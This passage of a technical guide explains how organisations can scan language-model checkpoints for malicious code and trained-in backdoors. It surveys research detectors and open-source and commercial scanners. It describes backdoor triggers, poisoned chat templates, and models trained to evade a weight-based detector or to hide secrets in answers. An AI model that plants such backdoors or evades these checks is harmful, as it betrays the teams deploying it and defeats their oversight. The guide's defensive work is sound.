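3. Test whether each phrase changes the model in the way a trigger would. The model may concentrate on the phrase separately from the rest of the prompt, or its answers may become unusually predictable.
4. Rank the phrases by how suspicious they are.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. It needs the model's weights and has to run the model, but it needs no clean copy or extra training.

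*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the results for models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, a miss rate of about 12%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

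The method may also fail on models that do not readily repeat their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This casts doubt on the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but the paper did not test the whole scanner, which prompts the model with template markers and tries many settings.

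### Comparing a model with its parent

Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted parent model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers responds to each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning the same parent tends to affect the same tokens each time, so the highest score is not necessarily suspicious. The token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes were similar, with a correlation of 0.78.

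Khilar therefore trains several clean models from the same parent, with five being enough, and calculates how unusual each score is:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is only 0.5. Another token scores 9, but its scores in clean models average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 6 and it deserves attention first.

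In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two models with about 360 million weights each. In a separate test, a version that only detects backdoors flagged none of six clean models.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep the suspicious scores low, the method identified none of the triggers, although every backdoor still worked. Model size is another problem, because Khilar did not test the full method on models with more than half a billion weights. A different weight-based detector, for poisoned adapters, had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with seven billion. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better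 than guessing.

TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, reached a similar conclusion. According to Khilar, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean models for comparison and much less well on large, complex ones. At present, a team should treat a warning from such a tool as a reason to investigate, but should not approve a large model solely because the tool found nothing.

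### Examining activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 on models that researchers had backdoored, including probes trained without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion weights, using triggers the researchers already knew.

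Those probes can recognise a trigger only when it is in the input. They could help to monitor a model in use, but they cannot find a backdoor in a stored checkpoint unless somebody happens to test it with the right phrase. A probe can also miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the text as English in the middle and later layers, so a monitor looking for French in those layers would have missed the switch.

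*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) used probes to examine whole models that had been trained to hide secrets in ordinary-looking answers. The researchers compared each model with its clean base and set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. Every model from the first stage of the study was flagged by at least one of two kinds of probe, but one kind missed Llama 3.1 8B and the other missed Qwen3 14B, so a team that tries this approach should use both.

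### Backdoors in the computation graph

Formats such as ONNX and SavedModel store the model's operations, so an attacker can build a backdoor from those operations instead of training it into the weights. An added branch could check the input for a pattern and replace the model's answer when it finds it. Kaspersky gives the example of extra layers that steal input data. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, an added branch is visible to a tool that lists the operations and their connections.

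The best check is to export a graph from trusted source code for the same architecture and compare it with the graph being checked. Unexpected conditions, custom operators and paths that bypass most of the model are worth inspecting. They are not always malicious. Some models, for example, use conditions to choose which part of the network handles each token.

Many teams optimise a model's graph before deployment, merging operations to make it faster. *(A)iSpy* describes a hidden branch that stays active after this step and becomes harder to see. A team should therefore inspect the graph before optimisation and do the optimisation itself. If the team accepts only safetensors files and builds the model with a standard library's code, the checkpoint has no stored graph to alter.

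### Vendors' claims of "backdoor detection"

Suppliers use the word "backdoor" for several different things, and a scanner that detects one may have no way to detect another. A buyer should ask which of these the supplier means:

| Possible meaning | What the product has to examine | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Code that gives an attacker access when the file loads | Imports, opcodes and known malware patterns | Miss and false alarm rates on malicious and harmless files |
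| An added layer or branch | The operations in the graph and their connections | Results for the buyer's formats, including optimised graphs |
| Learned behaviour with a trigger | The model's answers, activations or changes from its parent | Results on clean and poisoned models of similar size, with triggers the supplier did not choose |

According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the company's Xray product scans several file types, including PyTorch, H5 and GGUF, for malicious code. A clean result from such a scan is not evidence that the model has no trained-in backdoor. Microsoft makes the same distinction between its malware scanning for models and its research scanner for poisoned weights.

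A team can test a supplier's claim to detect backdoors with pairs of small models. It trains one model to give a harmless but odd answer to a secret phrase, and the other on the same data without the phrase. It saves both as safetensors and submits them under neutral names. A scanner that only looks for code will pass both. A product that flags both is probably detecting something unrelated to the trigger. The team should use at least five pairs, since someone guessing which model in each pair was poisoned would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

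The supplier should also explain what access its product needs. The language-model detectors described here either run the model or compare it with a clean parent. If the product does neither, the supplier needs to say what the product measures and show that the method works on models as large as the buyer's.

### Using the organisation's own training records

An organisation that trains its own models can examine the data, the parent model and the checkpoints saved during training, as well as the finished weights, which are often all a buyer receives.

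Searching the training data is probably the best place to start, because the ordinary way to teach a model a backdoor is to put poisoned examples there. The team should look for phrases that appear alongside an unexplained change in the answers, and check where those examples came from. Looking only for strange phrases is not enough, because some triggers in the reinforcement-learning study included ordinary wording such as "Answer Choices". The search is easier when poisoned examples are common. In the designs that Khilar used to develop the method, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of training prompts, but a real attacker might use far fewer.

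Saved checkpoints can help date a backdoor. If the team has a suspected trigger and 240 hourly checkpoints, it can test the middle one, discard half the range, and repeat. It needs at most eight tests to find the hour when the behaviour appeared, as long as the model did not later lose it. The team can then check which data the model was trained on around that time and who had access to the machines.

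The team can also repeat an hour of training from one checkpoint, using the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. This takes about 0.4% as much compute as a 240-hour run. Small differences are normal on large systems, so the team should repeat the hour twice to learn how much variation to expect. The check can detect changes somebody made to the weights in storage, but not poisoned data, because the repeated training would teach the model the same behaviour.

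These records cover only the organisation's own training. An organisation that started from a downloaded base model knows no more about that model's earlier training than any other user. It can check that the file's hash matches the publisher's release and run a trigger search, but a matching hash offers no protection if the publisher's training data was poisoned.

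## Open-source scanners

Free tools can find many payloads in checkpoint files, but an organisation usually needs more than one tool. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling deal mainly with pickle. ModelAudit checks far more formats, gguf-radar examines only GGUF files, and ClamAV is a general antivirus program that has few checks specific to models.

| Tool | Method and default | Formats | Licence and owner | Recent release |
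|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Import check; only denylisted imports count as infected | Pickle, PyTorch, joblib, NumPy | MIT; Matthieu Maitre | 1.0.4 (2026) |
| ModelScan | Denylist of imports, layers and operations | The same, plus Keras and TensorFlow SavedModel | Apache 2.0; Palo Alto Networks, through Protect AI | 0.8.8 |
| Fickling | Decompiling, plus an allowlist at load time | Pickle, PyTorch | LGPL 3.0; Trail of Bits | 0.1.13 (3 November 2026) |
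| ModelAudit | Separate checks for each format; allowlist for pickle | More than 40 | MIT; Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy | 0.2.45 (3 May 2026) |
| gguf-radar | Structure and chat-template checks | GGUF | Open source; Düzgün's Malspark project | November 2026 |
| ClamAV | Malware signatures | Any file below its size limit | GPL 2.0; Cisco | Frequent signature updates |

### Picklescan

Picklescan is the easiest of these tools to try. It extracts a pickle's imports, checks them against its own lists and prints the dangerous ones. The *picklescan* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows the output for a demonstration model, which includes the pickle's location inside the archive, the import `__builtin__ eval` and a count of infected files. Scripts can also use Picklescan's exit code, which is 0 if the scan found nothing, 1 if it found malware and 2 if it failed.

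Picklescan labels an import that is on neither of its lists as suspicious, a milder finding than dangerous. According to Chhabria in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Hugging Face shows suspicious imports only for information. A team's own settings class can therefore pass unexamined. The PyPI page doesn't mention a strict mode that would fail the scan on a suspicious import, so a team should check the help text of its installed version. The team can also call Picklescan from a short Python script and reject any file with a suspicious import.

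Picklescan's file filters can also change the result. Users can include or exclude files by name, and exclusions override inclusions. One example on its PyPI page scans only files ending in `.pkl`, so it would skip the `.metadata` pickle in a distributed PyTorch checkpoint. Picklescan also needs NumPy to scan `.npy` files.

The project is small but active. On its *picklescan* page, Snyk, a security company that rates software packages, calls the project's maintenance "healthy" and its community "limited". Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* page lists ten releases between 10 August 2025 and 9 January 2026, when researchers were reporting many ways to bypass the scanner.

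### ModelScan after the acquisition

ModelScan looks for dangerous imports in pickles, Lambda layers in Keras models, and TensorFlow SavedModel operations that read or write files. It rates the severity of each finding from low to critical and can write its report as JSON. Teams can use a settings file to change which imports and operations it flags.

ModelScan's basic installation cannot scan TensorFlow or HDF5 models without extra packages, according to Protect AI's *ModelScan* page on PyPI. A team should always use the `--show-skipped` option, which prints the files that ModelScan skipped. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026) entry lists ONNX as a supported format, but Protect AI's own table does not, so a team should not rely on ModelScan for ONNX files.

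The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025, according to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*. Protect AI's *ModelScan* page still offers the tool as free and open source, under a banner announcing the acquisition. TrustThink dates version 0.8.7 to 10 September 2025, and 0.8.8 has followed. A copy of Protect AI's GitHub page shows an update on 18 February 2026 and 36 open issues.

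That pace is slower than Fickling's or ModelAudit's. Protect AI also recommends its paid product, Guardian, for its latest scanners and support for more formats. New detection methods will therefore probably reach ModelScan late, if at all. It is still a reasonable second scanner for pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files, but a team setting up scanning for the first time in late 2026 has little reason to make it the main one.

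### Fickling's two kinds of check

Fickling can analyse a stored pickle from the command line without running it, and it reports a severity rating and the reasons for it. Python programs can get the same details from the error that Fickling raises when it blocks a file.

Fickling can also protect a program while it loads models. The line `fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()` replaces Python's normal unpickler with one that checks every import against Fickling's allowlist. If an import isn't on the list, the load stops with an error. This check uses only the allowlist, so it can disagree with the command-line analysis of the same file.

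According to *Fickling*'s PyPI page, users should switch on its hook before importing PyTorch, NumPy or anything else that uses pickle. Otherwise, a library that has already stored a reference to Python's original loading function will keep using it. The hook also doesn't check files loaded by a library with its own unpickler, such as joblib. Fickling can instead check only the files loaded inside a marked block of code, which is easier to add to an old program.

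A training team will soon need to extend the allowlist by naming additional imports in the `also_allow` setting. Each import needs the same review as an addition to PyTorch's list. Trail of Bits plans to keep expanding the standard list, and its developers will review imports that users raise on GitHub. That helps with public libraries, but few organisations will want to publish the source code of an internal class to get it reviewed.

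The hook complements PyTorch's weights-only mode, which does not cover programs that call pickle directly. A team could use the hook on training machines to protect the loading of `.metadata`, as long as a full save and restart still works with it on. The team may first need to add PyTorch's metadata classes to the allowlist.

Fickling had no releases between March 2024 and July 2025, according to Snyk's *fickling* page. Releases have been frequent since then. Fickling 0.1.13 requires Python 3.11 or newer, while ModelScan supports 3.9 to 3.12 and ModelAudit supports 3.10 to 3.13. A team that wants all three can run them on Python 3.11 or 3.12, in an environment separate from its training code.

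### ModelAudit and its scanners

ModelAudit is made by Promptfoo, a company that builds tools for testing AI systems. It contains 44 scanners, each for a type of model, archive or settings file, and runs the relevant ones on everything in a folder. It can report its findings as text, JSON or SARIF, a standard format that GitHub and similar sites can display alongside other security warnings. It exits with code 0 if it finds no security issues, 1 if it finds any, and 2 if errors occur during the scan.

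Three settings affect the result most:

- `--scanners` runs only the scanners that the user names, and `--exclude-scanner` removes some from the default set. To scan a pickle inside a ZIP archive, the user has to name both the ZIP scanner and the pickle scanner.
- `--strict` makes warnings fail the scan and extends it to all file types.
- The choice of optional packages at installation determines which scanners work. The command `modelaudit doctor --show-failed` lists those that cannot run.

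The JSON report records which scanners the user selected, according to PyPI's *ModelAudit* page. That record is worth keeping because a result of 0 from a pickle scanner alone is much weaker evidence than the same result from the full set.

One of the scanners looks for "potential backdoor indicators" in the weights. It concentrates on the final layer and measures how far the size of each output neuron's weights is from the layer's average, with a default threshold of three standard deviations. If the sizes in a clean image model with 1,000 outputs followed a normal distribution, one or two neurons would exceed that threshold by chance. The scanner also flags neurons whose weights point in a very different direction from the others.

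These checks have little value for a team that trains language models. Promptfoo switches them off for large language models by default because the weights in their output layers naturally vary so much. A team can switch them on, but a backdoor need not create an unusual output neuron. The PyPI page gives this scanner as its example of a "noisy or slow" one that a user might exclude.

OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, though the sale had not yet closed. OpenAI (2026) promised to keep building Promptfoo's open-source project, but described it as a tool for evaluating and attacking language-model applications and did not mention ModelAudit. Development of ModelAudit did not slow immediately, with 17 releases between the announcement and 3 May (PyPI, 2026). If OpenAI stopped developing it, the MIT licence would let anyone willing to maintain it continue from the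 existing code.

### Gguf-radar and ClamAV

gguf-radar scans a GGUF file without running the model. It looks for data outside the tensors and checks the chat template for the kind of instructions that the November 2026 attackers added.

Düzgün presented the tool on 27 November 2026, so it has almost no maintenance history to judge. A team should read the licence, pin a version, and test the tool's exit codes on a clean file, a file with harmless bytes appended, and a truncated file.

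An alternative is c4nary, which its PyPI page describes as an offline auditor for GGUF files that checks both their structure and their templates. It looks for template conditions that react to the user's message or add instructions, and for attempts to run Python. It also inspects any custom Python code that comes with the model, without executing it, and this check makes it broader than gguf-radar. Running both tools takes little compute because neither needs to load the weights.

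ClamAV provides a baseline scan of the scripts and compiled libraries in the folder. Picklescan uses the same exit codes, which its developer copied from ClamAV. By default, ClamAV skips files above its size limit and can still report a clean result, so a team should turn on the setting that raises an alert for oversized files. ClamAV will then raise an alert for almost every large checkpoint, correctly indicating that it has not scanned the file.

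### Files that a scanner cannot read

The tools report damaged or unfamiliar files in different ways:

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Picklescan | Exit code 2 if the scan fails |
| ModelScan | Exit code 2 for an error; 3 if it supports none of the files |
| Fickling | PyPI's page gives no exit codes or rule for unreadable files, so test this |
| ModelAudit | Exit code 2 for scan errors; its pickle engine reports "inconclusive" or "error" |
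| gguf-radar | Test with a truncated file |
| ClamAV | Exit code 2 for an error; oversized files need the extra setting |

ModelScan's exit code 3 means that it found no files it supports. It should return 3 for a folder that contains only a safetensors file and a GGUF file, because it supports neither format. If somebody adds a harmless PyTorch file, ModelScan should return 0, although it has scanned only one of the three files. A script that uses ModelScan should therefore compare the list of scanned files with the contents of the folder.

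ModelAudit's pickle engine, which Promptfoo also publishes separately as *modelaudit-picklescan*, has the clearest rules. According to its PyPI page, every scan has a status and a verdict. The verdict can be "clean" only if the scan was complete and found nothing, so a parsing error, a timeout or a truncated file prevents it.

By default, the engine fully analyses only the first million opcodes of a pickle. A checkpoint with a few hundred tensors should need far fewer, but a training script might also save the shuffled order of five million examples as an ordinary Python list, which takes an opcode for each number. The engine would continue to look for dangerous imports after the first million opcodes, up to a second limit, but it would report the scan as inconclusive. Saving the order as a tensor avoids the problem and makes the file quicker to load.

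A 512 MB limit also applies to each pickle inside a PyTorch archive. An ordinary `data.pkl` is far smaller, but one that holds XLA tensors can exceed the limit. The team should move these tensors to CPU memory before saving them.

### Which tools cover which payloads

The next table combines the projects' documentation with Chhabria's March 2026 comparison of formats. Chhabria works on ModelAudit, so teams should test the differences that matter to them. "Yes" means that the tool checks for the payload, but it may miss some examples.

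| Payload | Picklescan | ModelScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | gguf-radar | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a PyTorch pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Known malware |
| Code in a joblib file | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Known malware |
| Keras Lambda layer | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| File operations in a SavedModel | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Custom operator in an ONNX model | No | No | No | Finds the operator | No | Known malware in the library |
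| Custom Python code or loader script | No | No | No | Settings that refer to code | No | Known malware |
| Poisoned chat template | No | No | No | Attempts to run Python | Added instructions, in GGUF | No |
| Program after the last GGUF tensor | No | No | No | Not documented | Yes | Known malware in small files |
| Data hidden in the weights | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trained-in backdoor | No | No | No | Weak signal, off for language models | No | No |

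For an organisation that uses PyTorch, safetensors and GGUF, the smallest sensible combination is ModelAudit and gguf-radar. ModelAudit checks pickles, safetensors headers and settings files. Gguf-radar checks the two places in a GGUF file where attackers have hidden payloads. C4nary could replace gguf-radar if the team prefers it after testing.

This combination leaves two gaps. Gguf-radar does not cover the separate chat templates of safetensors models, so somebody should read each new template. Somebody also has to review any custom Python files, unless the team refuses models that need them. ClamAV is worth adding if the organisation accepts repositories with scripts or compiled libraries.

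Neither Protect AI's description of ModelScan nor Promptfoo's description of ModelAudit mentions a check for references to other local files, which leaves a further gap for teams that accept `.h5` files.

### What the team has to supply

The most regular job is updating the scanner, which means noticing new releases, testing them on known files and installing them. A compromised scanner can also give an attacker access to the organisation's models, because it runs inside the organisation and can read them. PyPI can confirm that the Fickling and ModelAudit packages came from their projects' automated build systems, but it cannot do this for Picklescan 1.0.4 or ModelScan 0.8.8, which were published by a different method. This confirmation does not mean that anybody has checked a package's code. A team should download each release once, record its hash and install it from an internal mirror.

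Triage takes more skill, particularly for a team's own classes. Python saves a class defined in the main training script under the name `__main__`, and ModelAudit's pickle engine flags any such class for manual review unless it is on the allowlist. In Chhabria's example, a file in `0xnu/mnist-ocr` creates an instance of `__main__.ImageTokenizer`. ModelAudit rated this as critical, while several other scanners reported nothing. Chhabria counts this as a success for ModelAudit but names no harmful command in the file, and many ordinary training scripts save objects the same way.

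An organisation that trains models could see alarms like this one routinely. Each finding from the pickle engine has a rule code, so a team can write a script that ignores known harmless cases. Each exception should cover only a particular class and the checkpoints that need it, because ignoring the whole rule would also hide findings about classes the team has never seen.

None of these tools keeps a complete record of an organisation's checkpoints, scan results and exceptions, though ModelAudit comes closest. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* page describes a web interface for starting scans and viewing results, and a team can send ModelAudit's SARIF reports to its existing code-scanning page. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling do not produce SARIF, so a team would have to write a converter to combine their results. It would also need to decide who may approve an exception and when it expires.

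### Control over rules and weights

In return for that work, the team can see why a file failed and change the rule the same day. It can update the scanner to recognise an unfamiliar class from a new training library without waiting for a supplier, or add the import used in a newly published attack to its own denylist before the next official release. All of the established tools have licences that allow an organisation to modify them for internal use. The LGPL and GPL conditions on sharing changes apply mainly when the organisation distributes the software to others.

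Attackers can read the same rules and test their files against them in private. Keeping the rules secret would help less than it might seem, because anyone can upload a file to Hugging Face and see the results from its commercial scanners. But a team can add its own short allowlist based on what its training scripts save. This list is hard for an outsider to guess, and even an attacker who guesses it has few functions to use.

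All of these tools can scan checkpoints on the organisation's own machines, so the weights don't have to leave, but file names and other details still might. By default, ModelAudit sends its developers usage data that includes the types of file and issue and a cleaned-up version of the model's name, but never the model's contents. It doesn't send this data when the environment variable `CI` is set to `true`, as it is in many automated build systems, but it does when run by hand on a workstation. Setting `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to 1 on every machine stops it. An organisation whose model names reveal unreleased products should do this before the first scan and also block the scanning machine's internet access.

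## Commercial scanners

Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer and JFrog sell scanners to organisations that want a supplier to maintain the detection rules and keep the records. Microsoft and Cisco include model scanning in broader security products. Much of the marketing is about public models, which a supplier can scan in advance. Private checkpoints are harder to handle because the supplier has never seen them and the customer may not want to send them outside the organisation.

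### Lookups and new scans

When a customer asks about a public model, a commercial service may look up the result of an earlier scan. A new checkpoint has no earlier result, so a scanner has to read the file. Suppliers tend to use the word "scan" for both.

The difference affects how to interpret the speed that Palo Alto advertises. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Supply Chain Security* lists a "scan response time" of under 200 milliseconds alongside more than three million third-party items already scanned. An earlier datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security*, gives 200 milliseconds as the response time of the company's API, which it describes as backed by a database of 1.9 million public models.

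daystrom's *Model Security Operations*, the guide to an unofficial tool for the service, reproduces real responses from March 2026. One is for DialoGPT-medium, a public chat model from Microsoft. The service last updated that record 0.13 seconds after creating it. The repository holds four copies of the weights in different formats, and the service could hardly have downloaded and analysed them in that time.

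New scans take longer. According to Palo Alto Networks, a new scan starts with the status "pending", and the customer's program must check back for the result. By default, the company's own client checks every five seconds and times out after ten minutes. The 200-millisecond figure is therefore almost certainly for a lookup. A small new pickle might scan just as quickly, since open-source import checkers are about as fast, but Palo Alto publishes no figure for new files. A team should time the scanner on one of its own checkpoints.

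### Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto got its scanner by acquiring Protect AI, which had sold it as Guardian. Palo Alto then sold it as AI Model Security. Model scanning is now one part of AI Supply Chain Security, which belongs to a larger platform called Prisma AIRS. The other part scans agent skills, the reusable instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities.

Palo Alto offers a local scan for private models. An administrator chooses rules in Strata Cloud Manager, the company's online console. Each set of rules, called a security group, applies to one type of source, such as local files or Amazon S3 storage. A client program on the customer's machine then scans the model, and the online service records the result as allowed, blocked or an error. Guardian worked similarly, with a container running at the customer's site and results going to the supplier's platform (Protect AI, *Introducing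 Guardian Local Scanning*, 2025).

Palo Alto claims that the model never leaves the customer's environment. A team can check this by measuring network traffic during a scan, because uploading a 14-gigabyte model would cause a noticeable increase.

The service does receive a description of the model. The log fields in Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* include:

- the model's name, version, author and location
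- the file formats, and how many files the client scanned and skipped
- the path of each file that broke a rule, and the function or operation responsible
- the ID of the person or program that started the scan
- any labels that the customer attached

The service also keeps a list of the model's files, and a hash of each file that broke a rule. In one of daystrom's examples, the record of a local scan includes the folder path on the user's computer, which ends in `qwen3-0.6b-saffron-merged`. That name reveals the base model, its size and what looks like a project name.

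Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models* warns that customers cannot delete a scan. According to its *Privacy Datasheet Prisma AIRS* (2025), the company processes personal data for model security on Google's cloud in the United States and will delete user IDs 30 days after a subscription ends. The datasheet covers only personal data, so it sets no deletion deadline for file paths or model names. A team with unreleased models should scan them from a folder with a neutral name and keep project names out of the labels. It can then retrieve the scan record through the API to see what the company holds.

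A local scan still needs a network connection. Every command in the scanning guide refers to a security group in the online service, and the guide describes no offline mode. An organisation with an isolated training network would have to copy its checkpoints to a connected machine or ask Palo Alto for another arrangement.

The default rules could also cause problems for a training team. The service blocked DialoGPT-medium, which had passed every check for malicious code, because some of its files were in unapproved formats such as pickle. The default group for local models has the same format rule switched on, so an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint would probably fail too. The team could set that rule to warn about raw checkpoints but still block finished models that break it.

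The file list for DialoGPT-medium shows that the scanner skipped `flax_model.msgpack`, a copy of the weights for Google's Flax library, although Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* (2025) lists Flax. Because a model can be marked "allowed" when some of its files were skipped, it is worth checking the number of skipped files.

Several client settings deserve attention before a team relies on the result:

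- The command-line client returns an error code for an unsafe model. A separate option, `--block-on-errors`, makes it do the same when the scan itself fails.
- A team that calls the scanner from Python has to write the code that blocks a model.
- For a public Hugging Face model, the service fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another. The team should give the exact version it plans to load.
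- When the client scans a model in cloud storage, it first downloads a copy, and by default it leaves that copy on the disk. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) describes the cleanup as automatic, so the team should check.
- The download has a default limit of ten minutes. A 70-gigabyte checkpoint would need a steady connection of almost one gigabit per second to finish in time.

### HiddenLayer

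HiddenLayer offers more choice about where a scan runs. The main options differ in what the company receives:

| Option | Where the scan runs | What HiddenLayer receives | Web console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | HiddenLayer's cloud | The model and the results | Hosted by HiddenLayer |
| Hybrid mode | Customer's own systems | The results | Hosted by HiddenLayer |
| Disconnected mode | Customer's own systems | Nothing | None |
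| Air-gapped platform | Customer's isolated network | Nothing | Installed by the customer |

In hybrid and disconnected modes, a program called the orchestrator receives each request and starts an isolated job to scan the model. The orchestrator stores the results in a local database and, in hybrid mode, also sends them to HiddenLayer's console using the customer's account details. HiddenLayer's *Hybrid and Disconnected Modes* states that model files never go to HiddenLayer in either mode.

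In disconnected mode, staff must read results from logs or through the API, or build their own display. The customer may also need to provide an object store, a storage system like Amazon S3, because the orchestrator accepts a reference to a local file only if the model is smaller than 2 gigabytes, and most language models are larger. HiddenLayer suggests MinIO, which customers can run on their own machines.

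Installing the scanner without internet access takes some planning, because the standard installer downloads its components from an online registry (HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner API* explains the process). In November 2025, HiddenLayer released a separate platform for isolated networks. It comes as one large archive and includes a local console, but the customer has to supply several supporting services.

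HiddenLayer's *Airgap Release Notes* warns that the airgapped version will get features later than the hosted service and will never support some features that need the internet. The notes do not name the unsupported features, but Model Genealogy, which traces a model's ancestry and architecture, may be one of them. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) offered it only for the hosted service and hybrid mode, whereas the AI bill of materials, an inventory of each model's components, was also available for self-hosted scanners. HiddenLayer recommends the hosted service to customers who can use it.

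For an isolated site, late detection rules would matter more than a missing display. The buyer should ask how long a new rule takes to reach the air-gapped version and who transfers the update.

HiddenLayer also supplies the scanner as a container that runs from the command line. According to HiddenLayer's *Command-Line Arguments*, the scanner returns exit code 0 by default even if it detects a problem, so an automated build would treat the scan as successful and continue. The option `--detections-are-errors` changes this default, and teams that use the container to block models need it.

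The container can send its results to the hosted console. If the user gives no model name, the scanner creates a random identifier, which is useful for unreleased models. If the user reuses a version number, the new result overwrites the old one, so a team that wants a permanent record needs a different version number for each scan.

HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* shows that the scanner's checks vary widely by format. The code execution category covers many formats, including pickle, Keras and GGUF, but the category for hidden programs lists only HDF5 and safetensors. A buyer should therefore test the scanner with a GGUF file that has extra data after its last tensor, the place where the Mir2k attacker hid a trojan. The category for files that read other local data lists ONNX, TensorFlow's SavedModel and PMML, an older model format, but not HDF5. The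 scanner may have gained checks since the document was written, but the supplier should demonstrate them.

The scanner may also miss malicious custom code. In February 2025 HiddenLayer changed it to recognise Python and shell scripts without scanning them, mainly to avoid error messages about unsupported files. A month later HiddenLayer added a check for `config.json` files that load code from outside the repository, but this check would not reveal what the code does.

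### JFrog

JFrog's scanner, Xray, works with Artifactory, the company's store for software packages and models. Xray apparently does not check every model a team keeps there for malicious code. The feature table in JFrog's *ML Models* lists malicious-model detection as available for Hugging Face models but unavailable for "Generic Model Detection". For a generic model, Xray identifies the format and adds the model to an inventory.

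JFrog's documentation does not make clear whether Xray analyses an organisation's own models in a Hugging Face repository. *Hugging Face Repositories* describes local repositories that can hold such models, but JFrog explains the detection as an automatic process that scans public models every few hours and adds the malicious ones to Xray's database. A new private checkpoint would not be in that database, whichever kind of repository held it. A buyer can find out whether Xray also analyses the file by putting a harmless test pickle, with an import that scanners normally flag, in both kinds of repository.

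In February 2026, JFrog's *Securing AI Models* presented a new, separate scanner for private ("1st Party") models. The command `jf malicious-scan` checks models on a local disk for code that would run on loading. Its listed formats include pickle, PyTorch, Keras, NumPy, SavedModel and GGUF, but not safetensors or ONNX.

JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes the command as a beta feature for customers with a licence for the AI Catalog, JFrog's registry of models. The JFrog platform doesn't keep the results, so a team that needs an audit record has to save the output itself, which it can do as JSON or SARIF.

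The tool reads models where they are stored, but the command has options for a JFrog server's address and login details. The documentation does not list what the tool sends to that server or explain whether the command works offline. The team should monitor the network during a test, then repeat the test with the connection cut.

Xray's main database has an offline mode, in which staff download an update, carry it to the isolated server and install it. JFrog recommends the normal mode, which updates hourly, for everyone who can use it. Offline updates help an isolated site recognise public models that JFrog has already found to be malicious, but they do not provide the missing analysis of new private files for generic models.

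For those public models, JFrog runs a second check to decide whether any code that executes during loading is harmful. JFrog also claims to show customers the decompiled code behind a warning, which would save analysts from decompiling it themselves. A related product, Curation, can block the download of models that JFrog considers high-risk.

### Microsoft, Cisco and other platforms

Microsoft's scanner, in public preview since April 2026, is part of Defender for Cloud, a service that monitors cloud systems for security problems. It scans models in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for training and storing models, and sends high-confidence malware detections to the customer's security staff, according to *New innovations in Microsoft Defender to strengthen multi-cloud, containers, and AI model* (parulseth, 2026).

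These models are already in Microsoft's cloud, so the scan doesn't move them to a new supplier. But Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* excludes any workspace that uses a private link, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet. Organisations with valuable weights are especially likely to use a private link.

Microsoft's service scans once a week and cannot scan files larger than 10 gigabytes. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour would produce 168 between scans, so the weekly scan cannot ensure that a checkpoint is scanned before training restarts from it. Microsoft also provides a command-line tool that scans models during an automated build. The announcement doesn't specify whether that tool uploads anything, which a team that stores its models outside Azure needs to know.

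Cisco includes model scanning in AI Defense, which mainly tests and protects AI applications. Cisco (2026) lists supply-chain scanning only in the Advantage package, not in either of the two Essentials packages. When the product runs in a customer's own cloud or data centre, Cisco promises that model data stays there and that Cisco receives only the metadata it needs to manage the service. The data sheet does not itemise this metadata or describe a fully offline mode.

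Cisco also scans public models on Hugging Face as their owners update them, and sends the findings to its other security products. Cisco's checks for unsafe code in `.pt` and `.pkl` files are available free in ClamAV. ReversingLabs scans models with its commercial Spectra Assure platform, which identifies a model's format and then chooses the analysis to match.

### Formats, limits and connections

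The table covers the factors that determine whether a product can work with an organisation's files. The entries are the suppliers' own claims.

| Product | Works offline | Main formats | Published limit | Storage and build systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | No offline mode described | More than 35, including PyTorch, safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, Keras and TensorFlow | 1,000 files per scan; up to 4 GB of memory | Local disks, public Hugging Face models, Amazon, Google and Azure storage, Artifactory, GitLab; GitHub Actions, GitLab CI, Jenkins, Azure DevOps |
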